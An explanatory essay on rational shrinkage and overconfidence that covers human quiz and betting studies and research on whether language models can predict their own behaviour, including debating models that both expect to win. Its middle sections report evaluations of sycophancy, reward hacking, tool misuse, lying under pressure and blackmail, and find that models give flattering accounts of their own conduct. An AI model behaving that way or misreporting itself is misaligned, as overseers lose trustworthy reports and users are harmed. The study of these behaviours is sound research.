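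Less noise about one's own score can't fully explain this, though. Even with no such noise, the formula gives the prior a weight of vL ÷ (vS + vL) when judging someone else. With variances that fit the hard quizzes, that weight is over a third, but the students gave the prior a weight of only a sixth. The students probably used the questions themselves to judge how others would do. A regression supports this. With prior expectations and the student's own score held fixed, each extra point in a quiz's average score raised estimates of others by 0.35 points and estimates of oneself by only 0.02.

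People who are less sure of a score should shrink their estimate of it more, and the students did. On hard quizzes, those who spread their probabilities over a wider range of scores overestimated themselves more (a correlation of 0.47), and on easy quizzes they underestimated themselves more (0.45). Part of this effect comes from the scale's limits, because when the true score is near 0 or 10, a wide spread of probabilities can extend only toward the middle, and its average must move that way too.

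### What the theory leaves unexplained

These results show that people adjusted in the right direction, but not by the right amount. Moore and Healy don't claim that people follow Bayes' rule exactly, and their predictions require only that estimates fall between the prior and the evidence. Many imperfect rules would also produce estimates in that range.

Averaging over all the quizzes is a stricter test, because shrinkage toward a correct prior can't make estimates too high overall. Before the quizzes, the students expected to score 5.36 on average, close to their actual average of 5.16. Afterwards, their estimates of their own scores still averaged 5.36, but their estimates of others' scores averaged 5.79, about half a point too high.

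One possible cause is a faulty prior. The students may not have expected a third of the quizzes to be so hard that people averaged less than one correct answer. But they got full feedback after every quiz, and neither overestimation nor overplacement declined steadily over the experiment. If the students could have learned the mix of quizzes from this feedback and didn't, some of the error is genuine bias.

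The theory explains why an estimate moves toward the prior. Its largest gap is that it doesn't explain overprecision, which is being too sure of the estimate. For each student, Moore and Healy took the range of scores whose total probability, according to the student, was closest to 90%. These probabilities averaged 90.5%, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. A rational judge with a correct prior and a correct view of the noise would show no such difference.

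The students were most overprecise before the quizzes, when they knew least. Their ranges contained the actual score 55.1% of the time then, compared with 85.6% afterwards. A wrong prior about how much quizzes vary could explain some of the early error, but it is a weaker explanation for the error that remained after they had seen the questions.

Moore and Healy say that overprecision reduces both overestimation and overplacement, but in their model the effect on overplacement depends on what the person is too sure about. Suppose the test-taker in the worked example has an impression of 9 and thinks its error variance is 0.25 when it is 1. Her estimates become 8.8 for herself and 7.6 for the other person. She underestimates herself less, but the gap between the two estimates grows from 1.1 to 1.3. If she instead underestimates how much people differ, setting vL at 1 when it is 2, her estimates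 become 8.3 and 7.7, and the gap falls to 0.7.

The theory also leaves out motives, such as wanting to think well of oneself. Moore and Healy accept that such motives exist, but a general wish to look good would not lead people to place themselves below others on hard quizzes.

### When the judge knows more about someone else

The same formulas apply to oneself and to other people. If the judge has a signal about the other person's score and none about her own, the two estimates swap. After learning that someone else got about 9 on an easy quiz, she should estimate 8.4 for them and 7.3 for herself. She should therefore underplace herself on easy tests and overplace herself on hard ones. A general tendency to flatter oneself would not produce this reversal.

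*Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (Moore and Small, 2007) tested this with a task that gives people little sense of how well they have done. In it, 251 students guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds in the easy version, or within 4 pounds in the hard one. Some students then learned their own score, some learned the average score of 330 earlier participants, and the rest learned neither.

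Learning their own score made students more likely to believe that they were better than others on the easy version and worse on the hard one. Students who learned only the average for others placed themselves about half a point above others on both versions, whereas the theory predicts that they would place themselves below others on the easy one. Moore and Small attribute this exception to self-flattery, which earlier research found is strongest when people know how others did but not how they did themselves.

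The students also departed from the rational benchmark in another way. They shrank their estimates of others' scores even though they had just learned an average from 330 people, which left almost no reason to shrink. On the easy version, they learned that others averaged 8.76 and estimated 7.90. On the hard version, they learned that the average was 1.27 and estimated 2.85.

In a further experiment, Moore and Small asked 113 volunteers to estimate the scores of two strangers who had taken the same trivia quiz, and showed them the unmarked answers of only one. On the easy quiz, the volunteers estimated about 9.5 for the person whose answers they had seen, and 8.3 or 8.8 for the other, depending on which of the two had also supplied a short autobiography. On the hard quiz, they rated the person whose answers they had seen only slightly lower than the other, probably because they didn't know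 the right answers and so learned little from what they saw. Unequal information can explain this pattern, but self-flattery can't, because the volunteers weren't judging themselves.

The way researchers ask people to compare themselves with others also affects the answers. In a trivia experiment with 255 students, Moore and Small calculated that the best comparison would weight the estimate of the other person about 80% as heavily as the estimate of oneself. The students weighted it 74% as heavily when they stated the difference in points, but only 39% as heavily when they rated themselves on a scale from "well below average" to "well above average". Vague scales can therefore add a bias that separate numerical estimates avoid.

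### Language models judging experts and laymen

Xu and colleagues adapted the quiz experiment to three language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They used physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level, in groups of ten. They asked each model in one prompt how many of the ten questions it could answer, and in a separate prompt for the answers. Unlike the students, the models made their estimates before trying to answer the questions.

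The models' estimates responded less to difficulty than people's do. GPT-4o's estimates responded the most. Across nine combinations of subject and level, they rose by about 0.8 points for each extra point of accuracy, compared with about 0.9 for Moore and Healy's students. They rose by only about 0.5 points when GPT-4o answered the questions and estimated its score in the same prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest that the other two models use a standard level of confidence whatever the task.

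Shrinkage can make estimates respond weakly to difficulty, but it doesn't fit the rest of GPT-4o's results. GPT-4o overestimated itself in all nine groups, including high-school biology, where it predicted 99% and scored 95%. In the theory, average estimates are too high below the prior mean (the score the judge expected beforehand) and too low above it, so they match actual scores at the prior mean. A straight line through GPT-4o's nine results puts that match at about 120%, which is an impossible score. For the single-prompt version, it is at about 103%. A prior of nearly perfect scores could roughly fit that version, but it would be far too optimistic for these questions. Either GPT-4o's impression of its own ability or its report of that impression was too favourable.

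To study placement, Xu and colleagues asked for estimates about an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. They then had the same model answer the questions in each of these roles. Their measure of placement was

(estimate for the role − accuracy in the role) − (estimate for itself − its own accuracy)

All three models' estimates were too high for experts and too low for laymen, compared with the models' own scores in those roles. For a randomly chosen person, GPT-4o's and Llama 3's estimates were also too low, while Claude 3's were close to balanced. Accuracy hardly changed between roles, so the differences came almost entirely from the estimates. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence reflects stereotypes more than performance.

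However, this probably does not measure a mistaken belief about others. To get the estimate, Xu and colleagues describe a person called A, a layman in physics, and ask the model how many questions A can answer. To get the answers, they tell the model that it is a layman. They are therefore comparing an estimate about a person with the language model's score.

Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and estimates 75% for itself. It estimates 35% for laymen, which is what real laymen score. When it answers as a layman, it still uses its own knowledge and gets 69%. The measure is (35 − 69) − (75 − 70), or −39 points, and the model seems to underestimate laymen. If we use the real laymen's score instead, the measure is (35 − 35) − (75 − 70), or −5 points, all of which comes from the model overestimating itself.

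Other studies suggest that this problem is serious. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on school and medical exam questions and found that models told to answer as weak students barely lost accuracy. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) had five commercial models play people who know little about a subject, and lists as a limitation that it had no real people of that kind to compare them with.

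Li and colleagues did have data from real students, which makes their study a better test of what models believe about others. They asked models to predict how difficult questions would be for students, then compared the predictions with field test results. The predictions varied much less than the actual difficulties, as we would expect from shrinkage. But they were also too low overall, so the models overestimated the students. Shrinkage toward a correct prior would not cause this overestimate. The models may have had a poor prior about students, or judged difficulty partly by how easy they found the questions themselves.

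Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence for bias when they varied the race, gender and age of the role. Both prompts told the model that it was the person described, so the estimate and the answers concerned the same person. Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave lower estimates in female roles than in male ones, although their accuracy stayed about the same. If a role doesn't affect accuracy, it gives no reason to change the estimate. The models may have taken the question to be about a typical person of that kind, but the difference would then be rational only if such people really differ on these questions. GPT-4o's estimates varied little across these roles.

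A closer counterpart to the students' task would be to have a language model estimate its own score and another model's score on the same questions, then compare both estimates with the actual scores. The theory predicts more shrinkage for the other model only if the model has better evidence about itself than about the other model, and both *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found little sign that models do. If they don't, a gap between the two estimates would need another explanation. One possibility is that models tend to trust their own output, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that they are more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

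## Whether language models know more about themselves than about other models

A model can be justified in estimating 81 for itself and 72 for an equally good rival, but only if it has better evidence about itself.

### What would count as private self-knowledge

A model can know more about itself than about a rival for ordinary reasons. If it has just taken a test and can see its own answers but only the rival's name, it has better evidence about itself. Anyone who read those answers would have the same advantage, but the difference in evidence still justifies shrinking the two estimates by different amounts.

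Private self-knowledge is information about a model that the model can use but an outsider with the same record lacks. It matters most when the model has no answers or results to look at, because without them, little else could give the model better evidence about itself than about a similar model.

A model with private self-knowledge should predict itself better than an outsider with the same record of its behaviour does, and better than it predicts other models. Either comparison can mislead on its own. A stronger model may predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicts itself, even if the weaker one has private knowledge. A model whose behaviour is unusually regular is easy for anyone to predict, so it may predict itself better than it predicts others without any private knowledge.

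Having every model predict every model solves both problems. Suppose model A predicts itself with 60% accuracy and model B with 50%, while B predicts itself with 65% accuracy and A with 70%. B is the better predictor and A is the easier target, but these differences cancel in the averages:

self-advantage = average accuracy about oneself − average accuracy about others

Here the self-advantage is 62.5 − 60, or 2.5 points, which is some evidence of private knowledge even though B predicts A better than A predicts itself.

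### A test across nine behaviours

*Strangers to Themselves* applies this kind of test to nine behavioural evaluations. They measure:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- accuracy on exam questions
- sycophancy, here giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees
- reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- misuse of tools under pressure
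- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules as a customer-service agent
- handing the airline's customer over to a human
- harmful acts such as blackmail when the agent's goals are under threat

Six of the twelve model entries are small and mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning on and once with it off.

Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often each model gave up a correct answer in that subject. They compared fifteen methods of predicting these rates and scored each by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

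The measured rates are noisy, so even a perfect predictor would fall short of a correlation of 1. The researchers estimated the highest correlation possible, which they call the noise ceiling, and dropped cases where noise made up more than half of the variation. Without this step, a low correlation could just mean there was nothing to predict.

The most important control is the generic-subject question, in which the model is given the same material but asked what capable AI agents in general would do. If a model has private self-knowledge, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers to this question.

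| Information given | Who predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
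| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody; the prediction is their average | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, the self-question did 0.03 worse than the generic one (95% interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better), so any advantage from asking a model about itself is small. The two questions also differed slightly in wording, but they still predicted equally well when the researchers removed every earlier "you" and changed only the subject of the final question.

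Two rows of the table make the outsiders look better than they should, because Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading a record and averaging many models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. Fairer comparisons still show almost no advantage for models predicting themselves. When six models each read the records of all six, their predictions correlated at +0.24 with behaviour when the record was their own and at +0.25 when it was another model's. With the exact items, a single model's answers about itself correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models.

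The researchers also asked the six models about each other by name. The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy by exam subject was +0.16 when a model predicted itself and +0.15 when it predicted another. Every other model predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, frontier models' predictions from the exact items reached +0.36, compared with +0.32 for the smaller models. The frontier models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

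These failures mean more where models really differ. The researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation belongs to the individual model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average ÷ noise ceiling)²

The share is only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Although there was much to know about rule-breaking, the models' predictions of it from the exact items reached only +0.11. They saw only the start of a long interaction in that task, so the weak result partly reflects how hard such interactions are to forecast.

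The researchers fixed their methods and main predictions before scoring the final test data. Earlier data had suggested a self-advantage of about 0.2 on both exam accuracy and tool misuse. In the final test data, it fell to +0.03 on exam accuracy and −0.11 on tool misuse.

### The rational estimate when self-knowledge is weak

A model that describes AI agents in general when asked about itself may be making the best estimate it can. Here the prior is the average for all models. If models' deviations from it have variance vD, and the model has a signal about its own deviation with error variance vN, the shrinkage formula gives

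own rate = estimated average + vD ÷ (vD + vN) × signal

Suppose models typically differ from the average by 10 points, and the signal is typically off by 30. The weight on the signal is then 100/1,000, or 0.1. If the signal puts a model 20 points below average, the model should lower its estimate by only 2 points. With no signal, it should give the average.

The same arithmetic makes the opening case hard to explain as rational shrinkage. If the first model has no specific information about the second, its estimate of 72 is also its estimate for an average model on that test. With a weight of 0.1 on its impression of its own performance, an estimate of 81 for itself would require an impression that it had scored 90 points above average.

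Weak self-knowledge can explain why models' answers about themselves and about AI agents in general predict behaviour equally well. It can't explain why one set of answers is consistently higher than the other. If the models are representative and their evidence about themselves isn't slanted, some will rationally adjust their answers above the average and others below it, and these adjustments will cancel out.

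### Whether the flattering shift is justified

In *Strangers to Themselves*, asking models about themselves made their predictions more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly harmful, it lowered the predicted rate by an average of 15 points when the model had only a description and 9 points when it had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, it raised the prediction by 7 and 2 points, respectively.

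A possible innocent explanation is that "AI agents in general" includes many systems worse than these twelve, and the models rightly believe that they behave better than most. If so, each model's predictions for itself should match its own measured rates, and its predictions for AI agents in general should be higher. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between each type of prediction and the model's own measured rate. Negative numbers mean that the prediction was below that rate.

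| Evaluation | Description: itself | Description: agents in general | Exact items: itself | Exact items: agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −9 | −1 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
| Breaking airline rules | −12 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
| Tool misuse | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | +15 | +28 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 | −33 | −18 |

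When the models had only a description, their predictions about reward hacking fit the innocent explanation. They expected AI agents in general to reward hack much more than they actually did themselves, and their predictions for themselves were almost exactly right. On the other five evaluations, naming the model increased the average error. When the models had the exact items, naming the model reduced the error on airline rules and lying but increased it on the other four. For tool misuse and blackmail, the models predicted that they would behave better than AI agents in general, but they behaved worse than they had predicted for those agents.

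If the shift reflected real knowledge, it should also be largest in the conditions where a model does behave better than other models. In tests with four versions of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

The self-question did slightly better on one measure, the average absolute error over all nine evaluations. With a description, this error was 25 points for the self-question and 27 for the generic one. The large improvement on reward hacking could account for this difference on its own.

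Part of the error may come from a poor prior. These evaluations put models under unusual pressure, and a model that doesn't expect this will predict too little misbehaviour from anyone, itself included. But a poor prior about the situations can't explain the shift between the two questions, because the evidence and difficulty are the same in both and only whose behaviour the model judges changes.

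The shift still doesn't prove that models hold a false belief about themselves. When the researchers changed only the subject of the question, 72% of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. A model that answers zero when asked how often it would lie may be stating a policy of not lying instead of forecasting a frequency. The answer is still biased as a forecast, whatever the cause.

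*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports what looks like the same flattery in 24 models. On average, they rated their own altruism at 77.5% of the maximum but chose the altruistic option in 65.6% of dilemmas. This is weaker evidence, because the models rated themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with general statements on a seven-point scale, and a score of 77.5% on that scale isn't a prediction of how often a model will choose altruistically. The study also had no generic-subject control. Models that rated themselves higher did tend to act more altruistically (a correlation of 0.36), but with 24 models this could be chance.

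### Evidence that models can predict themselves

The best-known evidence for private self-knowledge is older and concerns single responses. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about answers they had not yet written, such as the second character of their response to a prompt. Without training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples.

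Llama 3.1 70B then predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. The self-advantage for this pair averages about 15 points. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without retraining it to predict itself. It then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%, which suggests that it wasn't just recalling a record of its past behaviour. They propose that a model works out its likely response internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of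 a film review they would write, because such responses are too long to work out in advance.

Some critics doubt that such results show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may differ in ways that produce the gap. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply that found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, with no further advantage when predicting themselves. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that internal simulation would give a model privileged access, but argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires a model to represent its own internal states.

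These objections matter less for shrinkage. A model that predicts itself better than it predicts other models has better evidence about itself, whatever the source of that evidence. But if the advantage comes from similarity, the model should have almost as much evidence about a closely related model, and should shrink its estimate of that model only slightly more than its estimate of itself.

Singh and colleagues' other criticism is more damaging because it leaves the models with no information advantage. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the input text did at least as well. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

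Later results point both ways:

- Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted features of their own output, such as its fifth word, better than other models did, without special training (p = 0.021). The other models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from, however.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones.
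- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used training like Binder and colleagues' to have Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

The positive results are compatible with *Strangers to Themselves*, because predicting one response is a different task from predicting a rate across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* repeated Binder and colleagues' training and raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting single responses from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between the model's self-reported and measured rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. The paper suggests that a model computes its next response as it reads the prompt, so training can teach it to report the result of that computation, whereas no single computation contains its rate across situations. The paper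 did not test this hypothesis on the models' internal activity.

Training a model directly on its own rates worked better, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the trained model partly described how it had behaved before training.

### Predicting which answers are right

A model could predict its own answers exactly and still misjudge its test score, because the score also depends on which answers are correct.

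*Generalized Correctness Models* compared how well Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B could predict whether Llama's answers were correct. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knows more of the right answers. To remove that advantage, the researchers trained both models to predict from the question alone whether Llama would get it right. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

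This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama gets about 78% of these questions right and always predicting success would do about as well. A better reason to doubt that self-knowledge matters much is that Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on eight models' past results, predicted whether Llama's answers were correct more accurately than Llama's own untrained confidence did.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain how such comparisons can hide private knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another one as it processed the question. Both kinds of classifier did about equally well. But on about 80% of factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong. A private signal in Gemma that predicts whether it will answer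 correctly therefore also predicts fairly well whether Llama will.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activity now gave better predictions for every model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and perfect prediction. On mathematics questions, it gave no advantage.

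The advantage on factual questions is real but small. The published gains imply that on trivia questions where models disagreed, even classifiers using the target model's own internal activity scored only about 0.50 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A signal that a classifier can detect in this activity also may not affect the model's stated confidence.

A model's statements about itself can be useful even if they contain no information that only the model has. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that, across 38 tasks, self-rated effort and ability often predicted a model's failures better than its confidence did. They did not test whether another model could have predicted those failures equally well, so the ratings may largely reflect how hard a task looks to any model.

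The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if private knowledge comes from memory. Whether a model can recall a particular fact depends on that model, and it starts trying to recall the fact as it reads the question. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which is available to every model. Models differ more in behaviour such as lying or breaking rules, so there is more for each to know about itself. But a model has to estimate how often it behaves this way across many situations, and the wording of the question can make it more likely to deny the behaviour.

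A model is therefore most likely to have private evidence about its own score on a factual test where models tend to miss different questions. If it predicts very different scores for itself and an equally good model on a mathematics test, the difference needs some other justification, such as having seen its own answers but not the other model's.

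## How many can rationally claim to be better than average

We usually can't see the evidence behind one model's belief that it is better than another. But when a whole group makes such judgments, we can check them against each other, because only half of a group can be in its top half. In many studies, most people rate themselves above average. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect and have often taken it as proof of overconfidence. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) argued that perfectly rational people can produce the same result.

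### Drivers without an accident

In Benoît and Dubra's example, a third of drivers have low skill, a third medium and a third high. Over some period, their chances of causing an accident are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. At first nobody knows their own skill. After the period, each driver knows only whether they have caused an accident.

The share of drivers without an accident is 1/3 × (1/5 + 3/5 + 1), or 60%. Bayes' rule gives the mix of skills among them.

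| Skill | Share of all drivers | Chance of no accident | Share of accident-free drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| High | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 |

A driver without an accident therefore has a 5/9 chance of being in the top third. Their expected accident risk is 2/9, while the population's average is 2/5. So the 60% of drivers without an accident rationally rank themselves above average. Some of them are wrong, but they have no evidence of it.

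The other 40% know they aren't highly skilled, because highly skilled drivers never cause accidents. Across all drivers, the average probability of being in the top third is 0.6 × 5/9 + 0.4 × 0 = 1/3, which matches the true share.

### The limit on such claims

Benoît and Dubra proved how far this can go. Suppose a fraction y of a population believes, each with probability at least q, that they are in the top x. A rational population can produce these beliefs if and only if

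q × y ≤ x

"Rational" here means that everyone starts from the same correct prior, receives some evidence about themselves and updates by Bayes' rule. The drivers are exactly at the limit, since 5/9 × 3/5 = 1/3.

To see why a rational population can't exceed the limit, group people by the evidence they have. If everyone in a group rationally gives themselves a 70% chance of being in the top x, then on average 70% of that group are in it. The same holds for every group, so the average of everyone's probabilities must equal the share of people who are in the top x, which is x. At least a fraction y of the population contributes q or more to this average, and nobody contributes less than zero:

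x = average probability ≥ q × y + 0 × (1 − y) = q × y

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, illustrate the limit with ten people about to take a maths test. If seven of them each see at least a 50% chance of finishing in the top three, the average probability across all ten is at least 35%. Only 30% of the group can be in the top three, so at least one person is making a mistake. But six people can hold this belief without anyone being mistaken. Suppose the ten learn that six of them have advanced degrees in mathematics and the other four stopped at high school. Each of the six can then expect to finish in the top six, with an even chance of being in the top three, as long as the other four give themselves no chance of a top-three finish.

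Everyone can rationally believe they have at least a 50% chance of being in the top half, because q × y still doesn't exceed 50%. An experiment that only counts how many people think they are more likely than not to be in the top half therefore can't show overconfidence.

It also matters what people mean when they say they are above average. Benoît and colleagues describe someone who thinks there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. He has a 55% chance of being above the median of 100, but his expected IQ is 97, so he could reasonably say he is above average or below it. In Ola Svenson's 1981 survey, 82.5% of American participants placed their driving skill in the top 30%. That exceeds the limit of 60% if each of them meant "I have at least an even chance of being in the top 30%", but the survey didn't establish that they meant this.

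### Betting on a quiz

Bets make it clearer what a claim means. In their 2008 experiment, Benoît and colleagues analysed the choices of 129 people who were about to take a 20-question quiz of easy maths and logic puzzles. After seeing sample questions, the participants chose between pairs of bets on a $10 prize. One bet paid if their score placed them high enough among earlier test-takers, and the other paid if they drew a blue chip from a bag. Choosing the quiz bet implies that the participant thinks it is at least as likely to pay as the draw from the bag.

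| Bet on own score | Chance offered by the bag | Most who could rationally bet on themselves | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 100% | 74% |
| Top half | 60% | 83.3% | 64.3% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 60% | 51.9% |

None of the three shares exceeds its limit, not even the 74% that looks like the usual better-than-average effect. About a fifth of those who preferred the quiz to a draw from a bag with a 50% chance of winning switched to the draw when the chance was 60%, which shows that many participants were unsure of themselves.

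Staying within the limit doesn't show that people are rational. Benoît and colleagues imagine ten people facing a Japanese vocabulary test, nine of whom know no Japanese. The tenth is Japanese and almost certain to finish in the top half, so each of the others has only about a 4/9 chance of doing so. Only one of the ten should therefore bet on finishing in the top half rather than on a 50/50 draw. If three do, the group is overconfident, even though three in ten looks underconfident.

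Two stricter tests use more of the data. One compares the average of everyone's stated probabilities with x. The other checks whether, among the people who claim a probability of at least q, at least a fraction q are right. Like a calibration chart, the second test sorts people by what they believe.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, applied the second test to the same 129 people and reached a different conclusion. Of the 67 who bet that they would finish in the top 30%, only 22 (32.8%) did. In a rational population, at least half should have succeeded, and the chance of a result this low is below 1%. Among those who preferred betting on a top-half finish to a draw with a 60% chance of winning, 54.9% succeeded. This was also lower than expected, but chance could explain the gap.

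In a second experiment, they gave 74 students a similar easy quiz and asked each student for the probability of finishing in the top half. To encourage honest answers, they had a computer draw a random number after the quiz. If the stated probability was higher than this number, the student won $10 for finishing in the top half. Otherwise the student entered a lottery in which the chance of winning was the drawn number. A student who overstated their probability would sometimes bet on themselves when the lottery offered a better chance.

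The stated probabilities averaged 67.2%, when they should have averaged 50%, or at most 52% after rounding. The simple counts again did not reveal this. For example, 35% of the students claimed at least an 80% chance of finishing in the top half, well within the limit of 62.5%, but only 58% of these students finished there.

The students who answered all five practice questions correctly were well calibrated. On average, they gave themselves a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. Those who got three or four right gave themselves nearly the same chance, 68% or 69%, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half. If these students could tell how their practice had gone, they made too little use of that evidence.

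### Reasons to bet on oneself

A bet shows what someone prefers, which may not be what they believe. Benoît and colleagues accept that participants may enjoy betting on their own ability or want to look competent. Participants had little financial reason to resist these motives, because overstating a probability by 30 points cost them an expected $3 in the first experiment and less than 54 cents in the second. In the published article, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) claim only that their results rule out rational people "who care only about money".

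The participants may also have misunderstood the quiz. Suppose people with good evidence of their logical ability bet on placing highly in a logic test whose scores depend largely on luck. Fewer of them will place highly than expected, even though they judged their logical ability correctly. An unexpectedly easy quiz can also lead rational people to rank themselves too highly, as Moore and Healy's theory predicts. Benoît and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling participants how others had scored.

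Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured the pleasure of betting on oneself. Under the usual method, participants chose between a bet on their own performance and a lottery. Under a new method, they chose between bets on their performance in two tasks, so they bet on themselves either way. The comparison implied that the usual method had inflated reports by 18% over true beliefs. Under the new method, the average stated chance of being in the top half was 54%, which is still too high but much closer to 50%. At least 68% of the apparent overconfidence under the usual method was deliberate overstatement.

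Similar experiments have the same weakness. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated an older experiment in which participants voted on whether test scores or a lottery should determine a bonus. Nearly three-quarters voted for the test, and some of them said they preferred control over the result. Even without that motive, three-quarters would be within the limit for a rational group.

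### Two debaters who both expect to win

A debate allows a sharper test, because only one side can win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), language models debated each other and stated their chance of winning at the opening, rebuttal and closing stages. In debates between different models, the average stated chance rose from 72.9% at the opening to 83.3% at the closing.

The debaters' average confidence in winning should have been 50% at every stage. If both start from the same correct prior, each one's average stated probability of winning over many debates must match how often it wins, even if it has private information. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two averages add up to 100%.

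Private information can make both sides confident in a particular debate, however. Suppose each debater is equally likely to receive a strong or a weak set of arguments and can't see the other's. A strong set beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equal sets give even odds. A debater with a strong set should expect to win 65% of the time, and one with a weak set 35%. When both have strong sets, both rationally say 65%. But both are just as likely to have weak sets and say 35%, and the overall average is 50%. Private information of this kind can't produce an average of 72.9%.

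The AI jury used to judge the debates was unreliable, but the researchers didn't need to know who won, because no verdict could make both sides win.

The other conditions change the opponent or the rules.

| Condition | Average at opening | Average at closing | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10 |
| Identical models | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11 |
| Identical models, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7 |
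| Bets made public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 11 |

Each average covers 120 debaters, and all four rises are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

### Whether both debaters could be rational

The argument for 50% assumes a shared prior. Without one, each model could start with a prior that it debates better than most others, and both could follow Bayes' rule and still expect to win. At least one of these priors would be wrong, but a model can have a wrong prior without misusing evidence. Such priors could account for much of the 72.9% in debates between different models.

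This explanation is weaker when a model debates a copy of itself, since neither side is more able. A model might still overlook that its opponent is its equal, but the condition that states the odds rules this out. The models' opening figure there averaged 50%, which shows they could adopt that prior, so a difference in priors can't explain why they then moved to 57.1%.

The models had instructions to argue one side, so they may have been stating an advocate's confidence rather than a forecast, like a lawyer who tells the other side that the case is certain to succeed. If they were trying to impress their opponents, they should have bet higher when the bets were public. But the public bets were very close to those in the standard debates between identical models. The models could still have stayed in role even when nobody else saw their answers.

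The betting rule makes this harder to settle because, unlike the rules in the quiz experiments, it didn't reward honest probabilities. Some of the models' written reasoning showed them choosing bets strategically. The opening figure of 50.0% in the informed condition doesn't prove the models were sincere either, since a model could have repeated the number in its prompt. The high averages are therefore clear evidence that the reports were biased, but much weaker evidence of what the models would say if only accuracy counted.

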